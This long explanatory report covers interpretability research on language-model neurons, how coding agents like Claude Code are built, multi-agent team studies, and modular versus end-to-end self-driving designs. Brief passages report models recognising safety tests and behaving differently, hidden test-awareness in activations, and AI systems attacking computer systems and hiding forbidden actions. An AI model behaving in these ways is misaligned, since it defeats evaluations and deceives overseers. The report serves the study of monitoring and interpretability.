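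He attributes most of the remaining confusion to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to respond to further, related inputs during training. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its inputs were unrelated.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the 90% a rough indication. The figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the researcher includes. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. In small samples of strong activations that he examined more closely, about 97% of cases were not arbitrary mixtures.

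The InceptionV1 experiment is the best evidence here, because the architecture changed while the size and the data stayed the same. It shows that the disorder in that network was avoidable. The rise from 1.7% to 90% is weaker evidence, because the two figures come from different models, tools and criteria. An ingenious reader can find something in common between almost any two inputs, so a label such as "V shape" needs to predict what the neuron will do on inputs the reader hasn't seen.

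### Testing the labels

In November, Cammarata and four colleagues published tests of this kind. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. To test how many neurons matter at any moment, they first set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero for each token. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%.

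Next, they traced what drives each neuron and what later parts of the network do with its output. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the others. One exception was a neuron for Colorado that is occasionally used for tornadoes, and they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a short description of each. The researchers tested these descriptions in three ways:

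1. Another model read a description and judged whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
2. The researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired.
3. A model used the description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

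The first test is fairly easy, because a random passage is very unlikely to mention the *Titanic*. The third is more impressive, because the description had to lead to inputs that weren't used to write it. But a description can identify what excites a neuron most without being accurate about its ordinary activity, and the simulations worked best where the neuron fired strongly.

Other groups have reached similar conclusions about neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Jasmine Shone, then a fellow at Anthropic, and Lisa Dunlap, of Anthropic, looked at both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the running list. One neuron in a Llama model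 adds the name "John" when the text concerns a password cracker called John the Ripper, and also when it concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron would look polysemantic from its inputs alone, but its output is the same in both cases. Shone and Dunlap report that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a fact usually depends on many neurons, but that most of these represent something related to it.

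These results are less encouraging at scale. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the first Goodfire test on 23 open models and measured how many neurons each needed to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, which fits the claim that activity is sparse. But the largest model has far more neurons, so it needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. Even the Goodfire result leaves 320 active neurons per layer for each token, so someone who understood every neuron would still have to read 320,000 activations per layer to follow a 1,000-token reply.

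Another objection is that labels that work on ordinary text may fail in situations nobody has tried. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that people want interpretability partly to foresee harmful behaviour in those situations. The post suggests testing the method on gibberish, on attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and on puzzles whose pattern the model has to learn from the prompt. It also suggests checking whether people can predict the model's behaviour better from the explanation than from the prompt alone. That is a fair standard, and Goodfire's published figures don't show whether its descriptions would meet it.

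Established researchers have also been cautious. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds it interesting but doesn't think it changes the big picture. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Cammarata himself says that some readers have taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

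### From a neuron's job to the model's behaviour

A person can know every neuron's job and still not know what the network will do, so Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be right. The bank's loan network shows this with only two neurons. The first has a high activation when debt is large and the accounts are new, so a loan officer might label it "stretched". The second has a high activation when debt is small and the accounts are old, so the officer might label it "established". Both labels are reasonable, but the officer can't tell from them that the network will approve an applicant who has used 80% of their credit if the accounts are twenty years old and there are no late payments. The officer would have to calculate both activations and combine them using the output's weights.

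In a large model, small errors in the labels also add up. Suppose an answer depended on 100 neurons, and a reader could predict each one independently with 95% accuracy. The chance of predicting all 100 correctly would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Many of those errors wouldn't change the answer, so the reader would predict the answer correctly more often than that, but we can't calculate how much more often from the 95% figure alone.

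Labels can be useful even if they don't predict everything. In the lawsuit that Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagined, investigators wanted to know why the bank's algorithm rejected black applicants. A neuron that responded to addresses in poor areas and made rejection more likely would have been good evidence, even if nobody could explain the rest of the network.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested uses of this kind. They built a detector for harmful text by choosing neurons whose descriptions and top examples fitted the subject, then checking whether those neurons fired. The detector usually worked better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. They also steered models by adding a neuron's fixed direction to the running list, which worked about as well as methods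 that require training. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had hidden in a model through further training. So neurons seem most useful where people have no labelled examples, perhaps because they don't yet know what to look for.

The right level of description may also be higher than a neuron or a single token. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Der, Kamath and Thompson note that even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations from a sparse autoencoder, many of them about syntax or word choice. They tried averaging a model's internal state over a whole turn before looking for features. In one example, a user asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, and the assistant wrongly answered 95. The strongest features for individual tokens concerned digits and arithmetic, but the strongest for the whole turn concerned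 incorrect answers to number puzzles, which is what someone checking the assistant would want to know. The averaged features lost some detail. A judging model using them picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary features.

### Turning networks into programs and equations

A stricter test of whether someone understands part of a network is to replace that part with a program and see whether the network still works. In June 2026, *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* reported such a test on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier tokens to draw information from. Replacing 25% of the heads with programs raised perplexity by 16% on average. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and a 16% rise is equivalent to going from 10 equally likely tokens to 11.6.

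That is a small loss for replacing a quarter of the heads, and people can read, test and edit the replacements. But the remaining heads and the neurons were still trained, and the neurons seem to hold much of the model's information about the world. The researchers would have to replace far more of the network, without the errors accumulating, to produce a readable language model.

Small networks allow a more complete translation. In February 2026, another group decompiled small transformers that had learned simple sequence tasks. They rewrote each network as a long program, in a language designed to match a transformer's operations, and then removed the parts that did not affect the output. The result was often a short program that people could follow.

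In work that continues into 2026, McCoy, Soulos, Linzen and Smolensky have looked for equations instead. They propose that a network may encode a sequence as a sum of terms, each of which joins an item to its role. The encoding of "jump twice" would be roughly the term for "jump" as the action plus the term for "twice" as the modifier. In a 2020 experiment on a network that turned such commands into lists of actions, they subtracted the term for one word from the encoding, added the term for another, and let the network continue. Its output usually changed as if it had received the new command.

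These results support 1a3orn's argument in the dispute over inscrutable matrices that training can find a structure people can then recover and write down. They don't yet show that people can recover a program they didn't already know how to write. Any programmer could have written the command translator in an afternoon. Nobody has a program for judging whether a legal argument is persuasive, and it isn't clear that the same methods would find a short one inside a language model.

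### Networks trained to be readable

Developers can also train networks to be easier to read. In November 2025, OpenAI presented weight-sparse transformers, in which training forces nearly all the weights to zero. Each neuron connects to only a few others, which leaves far fewer paths to trace. On simple tasks in Python code, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

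One circuit determines whether a piece of text in the code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its kind to the end. A person can follow each step and work out from the circuit what would make it fail.

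OpenAI's researchers estimated that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of equal ability. If an ordinary training run cost $100 million, the sparse version would cost at least $10 billion. The sparse models the researchers trained were therefore much less capable than leading models.

Another method adds a *concept layer*, whose units people name in advance. A bank's network, for example, might score an applicant on "stable income" and "heavy debts", then decide from those scores alone. If the first score is wrong, a loan officer can correct it and see how the decision changes. In February 2026, the start-up Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with about 33,000 concepts that people had defined and about 100,000 more that it learned by itself. The company estimates that it reaches roughly 90% of the capability of comparable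 models.

This takes much less compute than weight sparsity but makes less of the system readable, because the layers before and after the concepts are still ordinary networks. Steerling also has an unlabelled channel for information that none of its concepts captures, which helps it to write well. Even a network without such a channel can pass hidden information through its concept scores. For example, a score of 0.62 instead of 0.61 for "stable income" could carry information about the applicant's address. Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that concept scores leak information of this sort.

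Cammarata's experiment suggests that making a network readable may not require giving up performance. The changes that made InceptionV1 readable were ones that engineers had already adopted to improve learning. If the same is true of language models, commercial pressure would, unusually, favor readability. But he shows this most clearly for an image network far smaller than today's language models.

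### Two teams stop aiming for a complete explanation

Cammarata has become more hopeful, but two of the best-known interpretability teams have turned away from the goal of explaining networks completely. Google DeepMind's team did so first. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they would choose particular safety problems and use whatever method solved them, and they urged other researchers to do the same. Nanda had already told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead.

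The team gave several reasons for its disappointment, including superposition. Sparse autoencoders still left large errors when they rebuilt a model's activations, with no sign that these would disappear. When researchers switch off one part of a network, other parts can compensate, which hides what the first part was doing. Models also increasingly work through long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, so explaining how a model produces the next token covers only a small part of what it does. The team saw some progress on models designed to be readable, but no sign that the techniques would become cheap enough for the most capable systems.

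The team's own work on sparse autoencoders had also gone badly. They had spent much of 2024 on it, expecting detectors built from readable features to cope better with unfamiliar text, but this proved largely false. Simple methods sometimes succeeded. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the measured rate fell to 0%, but only because the model recognised the tests. Researchers compared its internal activity on a single pair of contrasting prompts, subtracted the difference while the model ran, and found misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. This required very little understanding of how the model worked.

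If Cammarata is right, some of these reasons are weaker. Superposition would be much less of an obstacle, and researchers who read neurons directly would not need to rebuild activations with a second network. His findings do less to resolve the problems of self-repair and of agents that work for hours. Nanda and colleagues did not rule out complete explanation. They called it one bet among several and asked researchers to judge it by whether it helps with practical tasks.

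On 3 December 2026, two months after Cammarata's essay, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team now favours research likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but most of his reasons concern urgency. AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know why. Newer models could also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people could learn less by reading it.

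The team has had more success translating a model's internal state into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of the model under study. One copy receives a list of activations and describes it in words. The other receives only that description and tries to rebuild the list. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt list is close to the original, which encourages descriptions that contain the relevant information. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. The researchers confirmed their findings by other means.

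This approach doesn't open the black box in the way Cammarata hopes to. A description may reveal that a model suspects a test without identifying the neurons involved, and the translator is also a large network that nobody can read. The training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so a fluent one may still be wrong. Anthropic already runs some monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

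## How the leading AI systems of 2026 are built

A leading AI agent of 2026 has a large opaque model at its centre and ordinary software around it. Much of that software is modular and some of it follows written rules, so supporters of either design can find evidence for their view in the same product. Interpretability researchers mostly study one trained network at a time rather than the whole product.

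### A coding agent, part by part

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for writing and repairing software. Anthropic calls the software around the model the *harness*. The harness gives the model access to files and programs, loads its instructions, checks permissions and keeps the cycle of actions going.

Suppose a user asks the agent to fix some failing tests. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a typical sequence: run the tests, read the errors, find and read the relevant files, edit them, and run the tests again. At each step the model writes a request, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model then chooses the next step. No written rule fixes this order, and the model may take a different route next time.

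| Part | Written or learned | What people can read | What users can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, the language model | Learned | The text it produces, but not how it computes that text | They can switch to another Claude model |
| Tools, such as file search and a command line | Written | Every request and result, in a log | They can add or remove tools |
| Standing instructions | Written by Anthropic and by users | Ordinary text | They can add to them or replace them |
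| Memory | Text that the model writes | All of it | They can edit the files |
| Sub-agents | A learned model in a written role | Their instructions and the summaries they return | Their role, tools and permissions |
| Permission rules | Written | All of them | Any rule their organisation hasn't fixed |
| Permission classifier | Learned | Its settings, but not how it reaches a decision | They can adjust it or turn it off |
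| Sandbox (limits on files and network access) | Written | The limits | They can set the limits |

The memory is hard to classify. Users write standing instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md, and the model keeps its own notes on their corrections and preferences. The harness loads the beginning of those notes at the start of each session. The notes are easy to read, but no person wrote them, and they can change what the agent does later even if its weights stay the same. For automated jobs that have to run the same way on every machine, Anthropic recommends a "bare" mode that leaves out the memory and most other additions.

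An instruction to the model is also much weaker than a permission rule. If a user puts "never delete files" in CLAUDE.md, the model becomes less likely to delete anything. A permission rule against deleting files blocks the request itself. The harness first checks the rules that deny an action, then those that require it to ask the user, then those that allow the action, and it applies the first match. Anthropic stresses that Claude Code, not the model, enforces these rules, so they hold whatever the model writes.

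A user can deny the whole command line, and the harness then leaves that tool out of what it shows the model. A user can also deny only commands that begin with "rm", the usual command for deleting files. As with the bank's rule about debt ratios, anyone can predict what this second rule will do with a given command. But a short program could delete a file without using "rm". The sandbox can close some gaps like this, because the operating system enforces the sandbox's limits on whatever the command does.

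In Claude Code's manual mode, the user approves most edits and commands. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews them instead and is supposed to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, the harness applies written rules that deny an action or require asking the user before it calls the classifier. Anthropic has made auto mode the default for individual and team plans, with business customers to follow (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). The product is as modular as before, but by default a black-box model now reviews actions that a person used to review.

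OpenAI's rival agent, Codex, has a similar structure. According to teaching slides from UT Austin, both products have one set of rules for what the agent can access and another for when it must ask for permission.

The written parts can greatly increase an agent's ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two versions of its September model, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, reports that Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% on a test of reading specialised charts without tools, and 86.2% when it could crop the images and run programs on them. In a test of reconstructing three-dimensional parts from pictures, tools raised the average overlap between its reconstructions and the correct shapes from 0.437 to 0.843, where 1 is a perfect match. The weights were the same with and without tools, but the tools helped only because the network could work out which part of a chart to enlarge and what program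 to write. Almost all the judgement in such an agent comes from the learned part, while the written parts extend its abilities or restrict its actions.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Anthropic sells Fable to everyone with extra filters for areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and offers Mythos, with looser filters, to customers it has vetted. So a company can make two products that behave differently by replacing a module, without changing the network.

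### Experts and routers

Some language models are also divided internally, as mixtures of experts. In an ordinary transformer layer, every token passes through all the neurons. A mixture-of-experts layer has many separate groups of neurons, called experts, and a small router that scores each expert for each token. If the two highest scores are 0.6 and 0.2, for example, the layer runs only those two experts and combines their outputs in a ratio of three to one. Skipping the other experts saves computation.

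The computation is modular, but designers don't choose what each expert does. Training adjusts the router and the experts together, and if sending a token to expert 5 reduces the error, the router becomes more likely to send similar tokens there. If the bank trained a loan network with two experts, training could divide the applicants by any mixture of debt, late payments and account age that reduced the error, even if the designers had hoped that one expert would handle young applicants and the other older ones. By contrast, the bank's written rule 3, which sends anyone with accounts under a year old to a loan officer, is a router that people designed and can check.

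An engineer can find expert 5 in the model's file and delete it, but has no specification of what it should do to test it against. Replacing it with an expert from another model wouldn't work either, because the experts exchange long lists of numbers whose meaning depends on the rest of the network. In *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI*, Luthra (2026) similarly distinguishes mixtures of experts from more modular designs. Developers often still train mixtures of experts end to end, and the usual purpose of the routing is efficiency. Luthra would prefer a controller that chooses among separately trained modules for vision, speech and language, so that people could see which modules contributed to an answer.

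*Model routing* is closer to modular design. A product sends each request to one of several complete models, which the product's maker can name, test and replace separately. In Claude Code, users can choose the model themselves, for instance by using the Sonnet model for most work and Opus for difficult design decisions.

Software can route requests from one model to another. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on long programming tasks, its safety classifiers passed some turns to an older model, Claude Opus 5. This happened at least once in 72% of the runs, but affected fewer than 1% of all turns. People chose the fallback model, and a log can show which model answered. A learned judgement triggers the switch, and Anthropic accepts that its classifiers will sometimes block harmless requests. Model routing is therefore modular for the purposes of inspection and replacement, even if the decision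 about where to send a request is opaque.

### One agent or several

Claude Code's sub-agents resemble the separate services in Drexler's model because each has its own task, instructions and tools. Developers have a reason to build such teams if they do better work than a single agent. But five agents usually use more computation than one, so a fair test has to give the team and the single agent the same amount.

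Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared 260 configurations of this kind in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested up to nine models on six sets of tasks, running each model as a single agent and in four kinds of team, with the total number of steps matched. The teams differed in whether a lead agent coordinated the work and whether members could communicate with each other.

| Task | Single agent's average score | Change with a team, from worst to best |
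|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score, so the best financial team reached 63.1%. Teams did 0.3% worse on average across all tasks, but the differences between tasks are much more informative. The command-line and bug-fixing tests used only 20 tasks per configuration, so the small differences there may be due to chance.

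The records of individual runs help explain the two extremes. A financial question divides naturally among agents. One can read the news and regulations, another can read the company's filings, and a third can examine the effects on its operations, before a lead agent combines their findings. Crafting a wall in Minecraft takes three steps that depend on each other: looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the wall. When a team split this up, one agent researched a recipe that was available instantly, and another checked an inventory that all the agents could already see. Their messages used up steps that a single agent could have spent on the task.

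Kim and colleagues also tried to predict which design would perform best from features of the task and the model. Their method picked the best of the five designs for 87% of the configurations they had held back, compared with 20% for guessing. But it explained only about 37% of the variation in scores, so it was much better at choosing a design than at predicting its score.

There is a simple theoretical reason to expect single agents to do well. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent has read, and *M* a message that one team member writes from *C* for another. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply a standard result from information theory:

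*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

Here *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. The message can't reveal more about the answer than the material it came from, because an agent with the full material could write the same message itself and then answer from it. The argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of what it has read. Real models often overlook things in long texts, so a team that divides the reading may do better.

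Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with teams of agents on questions that require combining several facts, giving both the same number of reasoning tokens. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% and the best team design 38.0%. With 100 tokens, which is too few for much reasoning, the single agent got 29.0% and the best team 37.0%. At every budget above 100 tokens, the single agent was best or statistically tied for best.

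Many reported gains from teams may come from the extra computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine studies with 516 team configurations and separated comparisons with one quick answer from comparisons with a stronger alternative, such as a vote among several independent answers by the same model. Teams did no better than the stronger alternatives in 74% of comparisons. Teams beat a single quick answer in 123 cases, but lost their lead in 53 of them once the single model could also answer several times and vote. Six of the nine studies were designed to test sceptical claims about teams, so the 74% doesn't measure how often teams fail in general.

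Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran an experiment that bears on Drexler's proposal to give each component only part of the information. Five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, each received some of the evidence needed to choose between four candidates. They debated for three rounds and were right 18.2% of the time, worse than guessing. One copy with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time. A stronger model would probably combine the evidence better, but the result shows that withholding information can make a system much less capable.

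*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) was the only study in the review in which teams did better on average. On a set of difficult exam questions, debate scored 1.3 percentage points higher than voting with a similar amount of computing, and a design in which models build on each other's answers scored 2.7 points higher.

Newer commercial models also do better in teams when the budget isn't fixed. In Anthropic's results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% alone and 93.3% as a team, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.3% and 88.5% (R&D World, 2026). In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, agents had to rebuild 166 programs using their documentation and a copy they could run but whose code they couldn't read. A team of five reached a score of 0.6 about twice as fast as one agent, and a lead agent that could create its own sub-agents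 had the highest final score. Both kinds of team needed more tokens than one agent to reach a given score.

Kim and colleagues estimated that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The BrowseComp results are far above that, so the limit probably depends on the fixed budget or the older models they used. Customers will often pay more to get a job done sooner, so companies have a reason to sell teams of agents even where a single agent would be more efficient.

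These results don't show a move towards specialised or readable components, though. The five agents in Anthropic's team had the same tools, task description and underlying model. Their messages give people more to read, but each agent is as opaque as one working alone would be.

### How earlier forecasts have done

Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* is a transcript of a 2013 meeting. In it, Muehlhauser guessed that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", and that this would be very different from what people would design if they thought about safety from the start.

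This was about half right. Claude Code does combine machine learning with many other pieces, including permission rules and classifiers that its makers added around a separately trained network. The "kluge" is mainly the harness, though. Claude Code's generality comes from one network that can read charts, write programs and plan a project, rather than from many narrow algorithms joined together.

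Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, asked at the same meeting whether MIRI imagined "putting 80 modules together like Legos", and at what level designers had to start thinking about the system's goals. He suggested that Google might sell a trained vision module, and asked whether Yudkowsky would put it in a safe AI. Yudkowsky was fairly comfortable with a learned module that only supplied beliefs about the world. He worried more about components that choose actions, especially ones that could modify the system. He was also much more pessimistic about building a powerful system first and trying to add a safe architecture afterwards.

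Today's agents combine these functions in one network, which both interprets an error message and decides which file to change. The harness can only refuse or undo some of the network's choices, so an opaque part of the system does the job for which Yudkowsky most wanted a rigorous design.

In the more recent *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is an AGI by itself. In their example, one agent finds the news and company filings for a financial report, another extracts the figures, a third runs the calculations, and an orchestrator writes the summary. They argue that the best models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses will use cheaper specialists and need routers to find the right one. They don't rule out AGI arising as a single system, but say a patchwork could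 emerge gradually without anyone noticing.

The patchwork that Tomašev and colleagues described has partly emerged. Claude Code can create sub-agents and connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, one of the common standards they considered essential to a patchwork. The gains that Kim and colleagues found in financial analysis also support dividing up that kind of work.

The premises about individual models are more out of date. In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models could complete software tasks only if the tasks would take a person less than three hours. By September 2026, a single Fable 5.1 agent passed 87.6% of the hidden tests when rebuilding programs that ranged from small utilities to the database system SQLite. Many of these programs would take a programmer far longer than three hours to rebuild. One agent can now also do every job in the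 financial example, because the same model can search, read documents and run code.

The argument from cost is still plausible, but it doesn't necessarily favour specialised models, because users can make a general model cheaper to run by having it reason less. On a programming test run by the software company Cursor, Fable 5.1 at medium effort scored 68.0% at $3.53 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort scored 67.2% at $5.69. The cheaper option for a simple job may therefore be the same general model on a lower setting, or a smaller general model, rather than a specialised one.

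Tomašev and colleagues suggest treating a network of agents as a patchwork AGI if it routinely solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. On BrowseComp, teams of agents solve a few more tasks than one agent does, but the test covers only one area and the teams probably used more computation. The evidence so far fits a patchwork of copies of a very general model better than a patchwork of specialists.

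The accuracy of the neurosymbolic forecasts depends on how "neurosymbolic" is defined. If the term covers any network that writes and runs programs, as in the ARC-AGI tests, Marcus was right, and Fable 5.1's much higher chart scores with tools are further evidence. A narrower definition requires that people design the symbolic structure and that the system reason through it. No leading agent described here meets that definition, because the network determines when to write a program, what to put in it and whether to use the answer.

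Luthra's proposal is closer to the narrow sense, with people deciding which modules exist and how they connect. Luthra argues that future systems should move beyond single end-to-end networks but concedes that such networks perform very well. The supporting experiment found that dividing a language model's internal features by subject made them more stable, but this is far from showing that a modular system could match the leading models.

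## Self-driving cars, where both designs do the same job

Nobody has built a general AI out of readable parts, so we can't compare agents like Claude Code with one. Driving is a much narrower task, but companies have tried both designs on public roads long enough to produce crash statistics.

### The modular stack

The traditional design is a chain of modules that engineers call a stack. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) divides it into sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses) supply the raw data. Each later stage receives a record from the stage before it and passes on a new one.

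Suppose a car is travelling at 12 metres per second, about 27 miles per hour, when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 24 metres ahead. With illustrative numbers, the records might look like this:

| Stage | What it passes on | A fault an engineer could find there |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Pedestrian, 24 m ahead, 2.5 m to the right of the car's path, moving left at 1.25 m/s | The pedestrian is missing or has the wrong label |
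| Prediction | The pedestrian will enter the car's path in 2 seconds, just as the car arrives | A forecast that the pedestrian will wait |
| Planning | Brake hard and stop within 15 m | A plan to keep going |
| Control | The brake pressure for that plan | Too little pressure |

Suppose the car brakes one second late. It has 12 metres left but needs 15 to stop, so it hits the pedestrian at about half its original speed. An engineer can look through the log for the first wrong record. If the perception module listed the pedestrian on time but the prediction module predicted they would wait at the kerb, the engineer can retrain the prediction module without changing the others. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* that engineers can update one module without proving the whole car safe again, as long as the interfaces stay fixed and each module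 meets its specification.

The modules themselves are often trained networks, so the engineer may learn that perception missed the pedestrian but not why.

### What the records leave out

A perception module typically passes on a labeled box around each object, and Kapse notes that this omits context that could improve the decision. In the example, the camera may have recorded that the pedestrian was looking at a phone, and the lidar may have picked up faint reflections from feet under the van before the pedestrian appeared. The planner receives neither clue if the record has no field for where people are looking and lists only objects detected with high confidence.

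Ullrich and colleagues compare two roads with similar free space ahead. One is a motorway with a queue in the next lane. The other runs past a school where a bus is waiting and lessons have just ended, so children may cross between parked vehicles. A planner that receives only a map of the free space lacks the information it needs to slow down near the school. Programmers could add a field for schools, then one for school holidays, and so on, but they would soon have the same trouble with exceptions as Cyc's staff did.

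The stages also depend on each other. The car's plan depends on whether it predicts that the pedestrian will step out, which may itself depend on whether the car slows down. According to Ullrich and colleagues, cars drive more aggressively if their predictions take their own plans into account. They conclude that checking modules separately has limits, because the car can drive badly even when every value passed between modules is valid.

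### The same pedestrian in an end-to-end car

An end-to-end network turns sensor data directly into driving commands. An early example is ALVINN, from 1989. According to Kapse, its inputs were a camera image of 30 by 32 units and a laser image of 8 by 32. These fed 29 neurons, which fed 46 outputs that mostly represented turns from sharp left to sharp right. Nobody assigned any of the 29 neurons to detect lanes or kerbs.

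Developers can train such a network to imitate human drivers, or they can use reinforcement learning, which rewards progress and penalizes collisions. Modern networks are far larger than ALVINN but work on the same principle.

When the pedestrian steps out, the pixel values change, which changes the activations, and the output shifts from holding speed to braking. The pedestrian's phone and feet can affect the output directly if similar clues were useful in training, even if no programmer thought of them.

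If this car brakes late, the engineer has the recording, the command and a huge number of unlabelled activations in between. The engineer can rerun the recording with the van removed or the pedestrian in brighter clothes, and see when the network brakes in time. These tests can find what triggers the fault, but they may not show whether the network failed to detect the pedestrian or predicted that they would wait. The network may not even represent detection and prediction as separate steps. The obvious remedy is to train on more scenes like this one, but that can change any of the weights, so the engineer then has to retest all of the car's driving, not only its behaviour near vans.

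### Modules trained as a whole

Developers can also train several modules together. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, points out that "end-to-end" describes how a system learns, not how many parts it has. He is quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system of this kind with three main parts:

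- A sensor fusion encoder combines the camera, lidar and radar data and quickly identifies objects.
- A vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, for example, the lane may be clear but the car should still turn round or take another route.
- A decoder uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to propose a path for the car.

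The encoder passes on a readable list of objects, but also *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers whose format is learned in training. If the decoder proposes a bad path during training, the correction passes back through the encoder and changes what the encoder puts in the embeddings.

In the van example, an engineer could check when the pedestrian first appeared in the object list. The embeddings could also carry information about the phone and the feet, which the older design would have discarded. But the decoder might brake late because of something in the embeddings that isn't in the list. A correct list rules out one kind of fault but doesn't fully explain the decision. Networks with a concept layer have a similar weakness.

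### What Waymo and Tesla now use

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) rejects both a fully modular design and a purely end-to-end one. Early self-driving cars had separate models for pedestrians, car tracking and traffic lights, which Waymo calls "modular spaghetti" that nobody can maintain at scale. But Waymo also says a pure end-to-end system risks failures that people can't explain. Its cars therefore have a separate validation layer, which checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and can block a dangerous one.

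Waymo's validation layer resembles the monitor in Ammann's plan, which watches an untrusted controller. But Waymo describes this layer as AI-based too, and has not published a proof that it catches every dangerous path. Waymo bases its safety claim mainly on testing and experience.

Waymo's driving system is therefore only partly modular. Each part has a known job, and engineers can test some of the parts' outputs separately. But the parts are trained together and exchange embeddings, so replacing one would probably mean retraining the others. Waymo's cars no longer run on a collection of handwritten rules, though many people believe they do.

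Tesla has gone further. Understanding AI reports that Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said the company used to prefer explicit modules because they were easier to debug, but that "codifying human values was really difficult". For instance, a programmer would have to decide how long a car should hold up traffic before it passes a cyclist. According to Tesla's release notes for version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software (FSD), a single network for city streets replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++ code. That figure doesn't show how much handwritten code remains elsewhere in the car.

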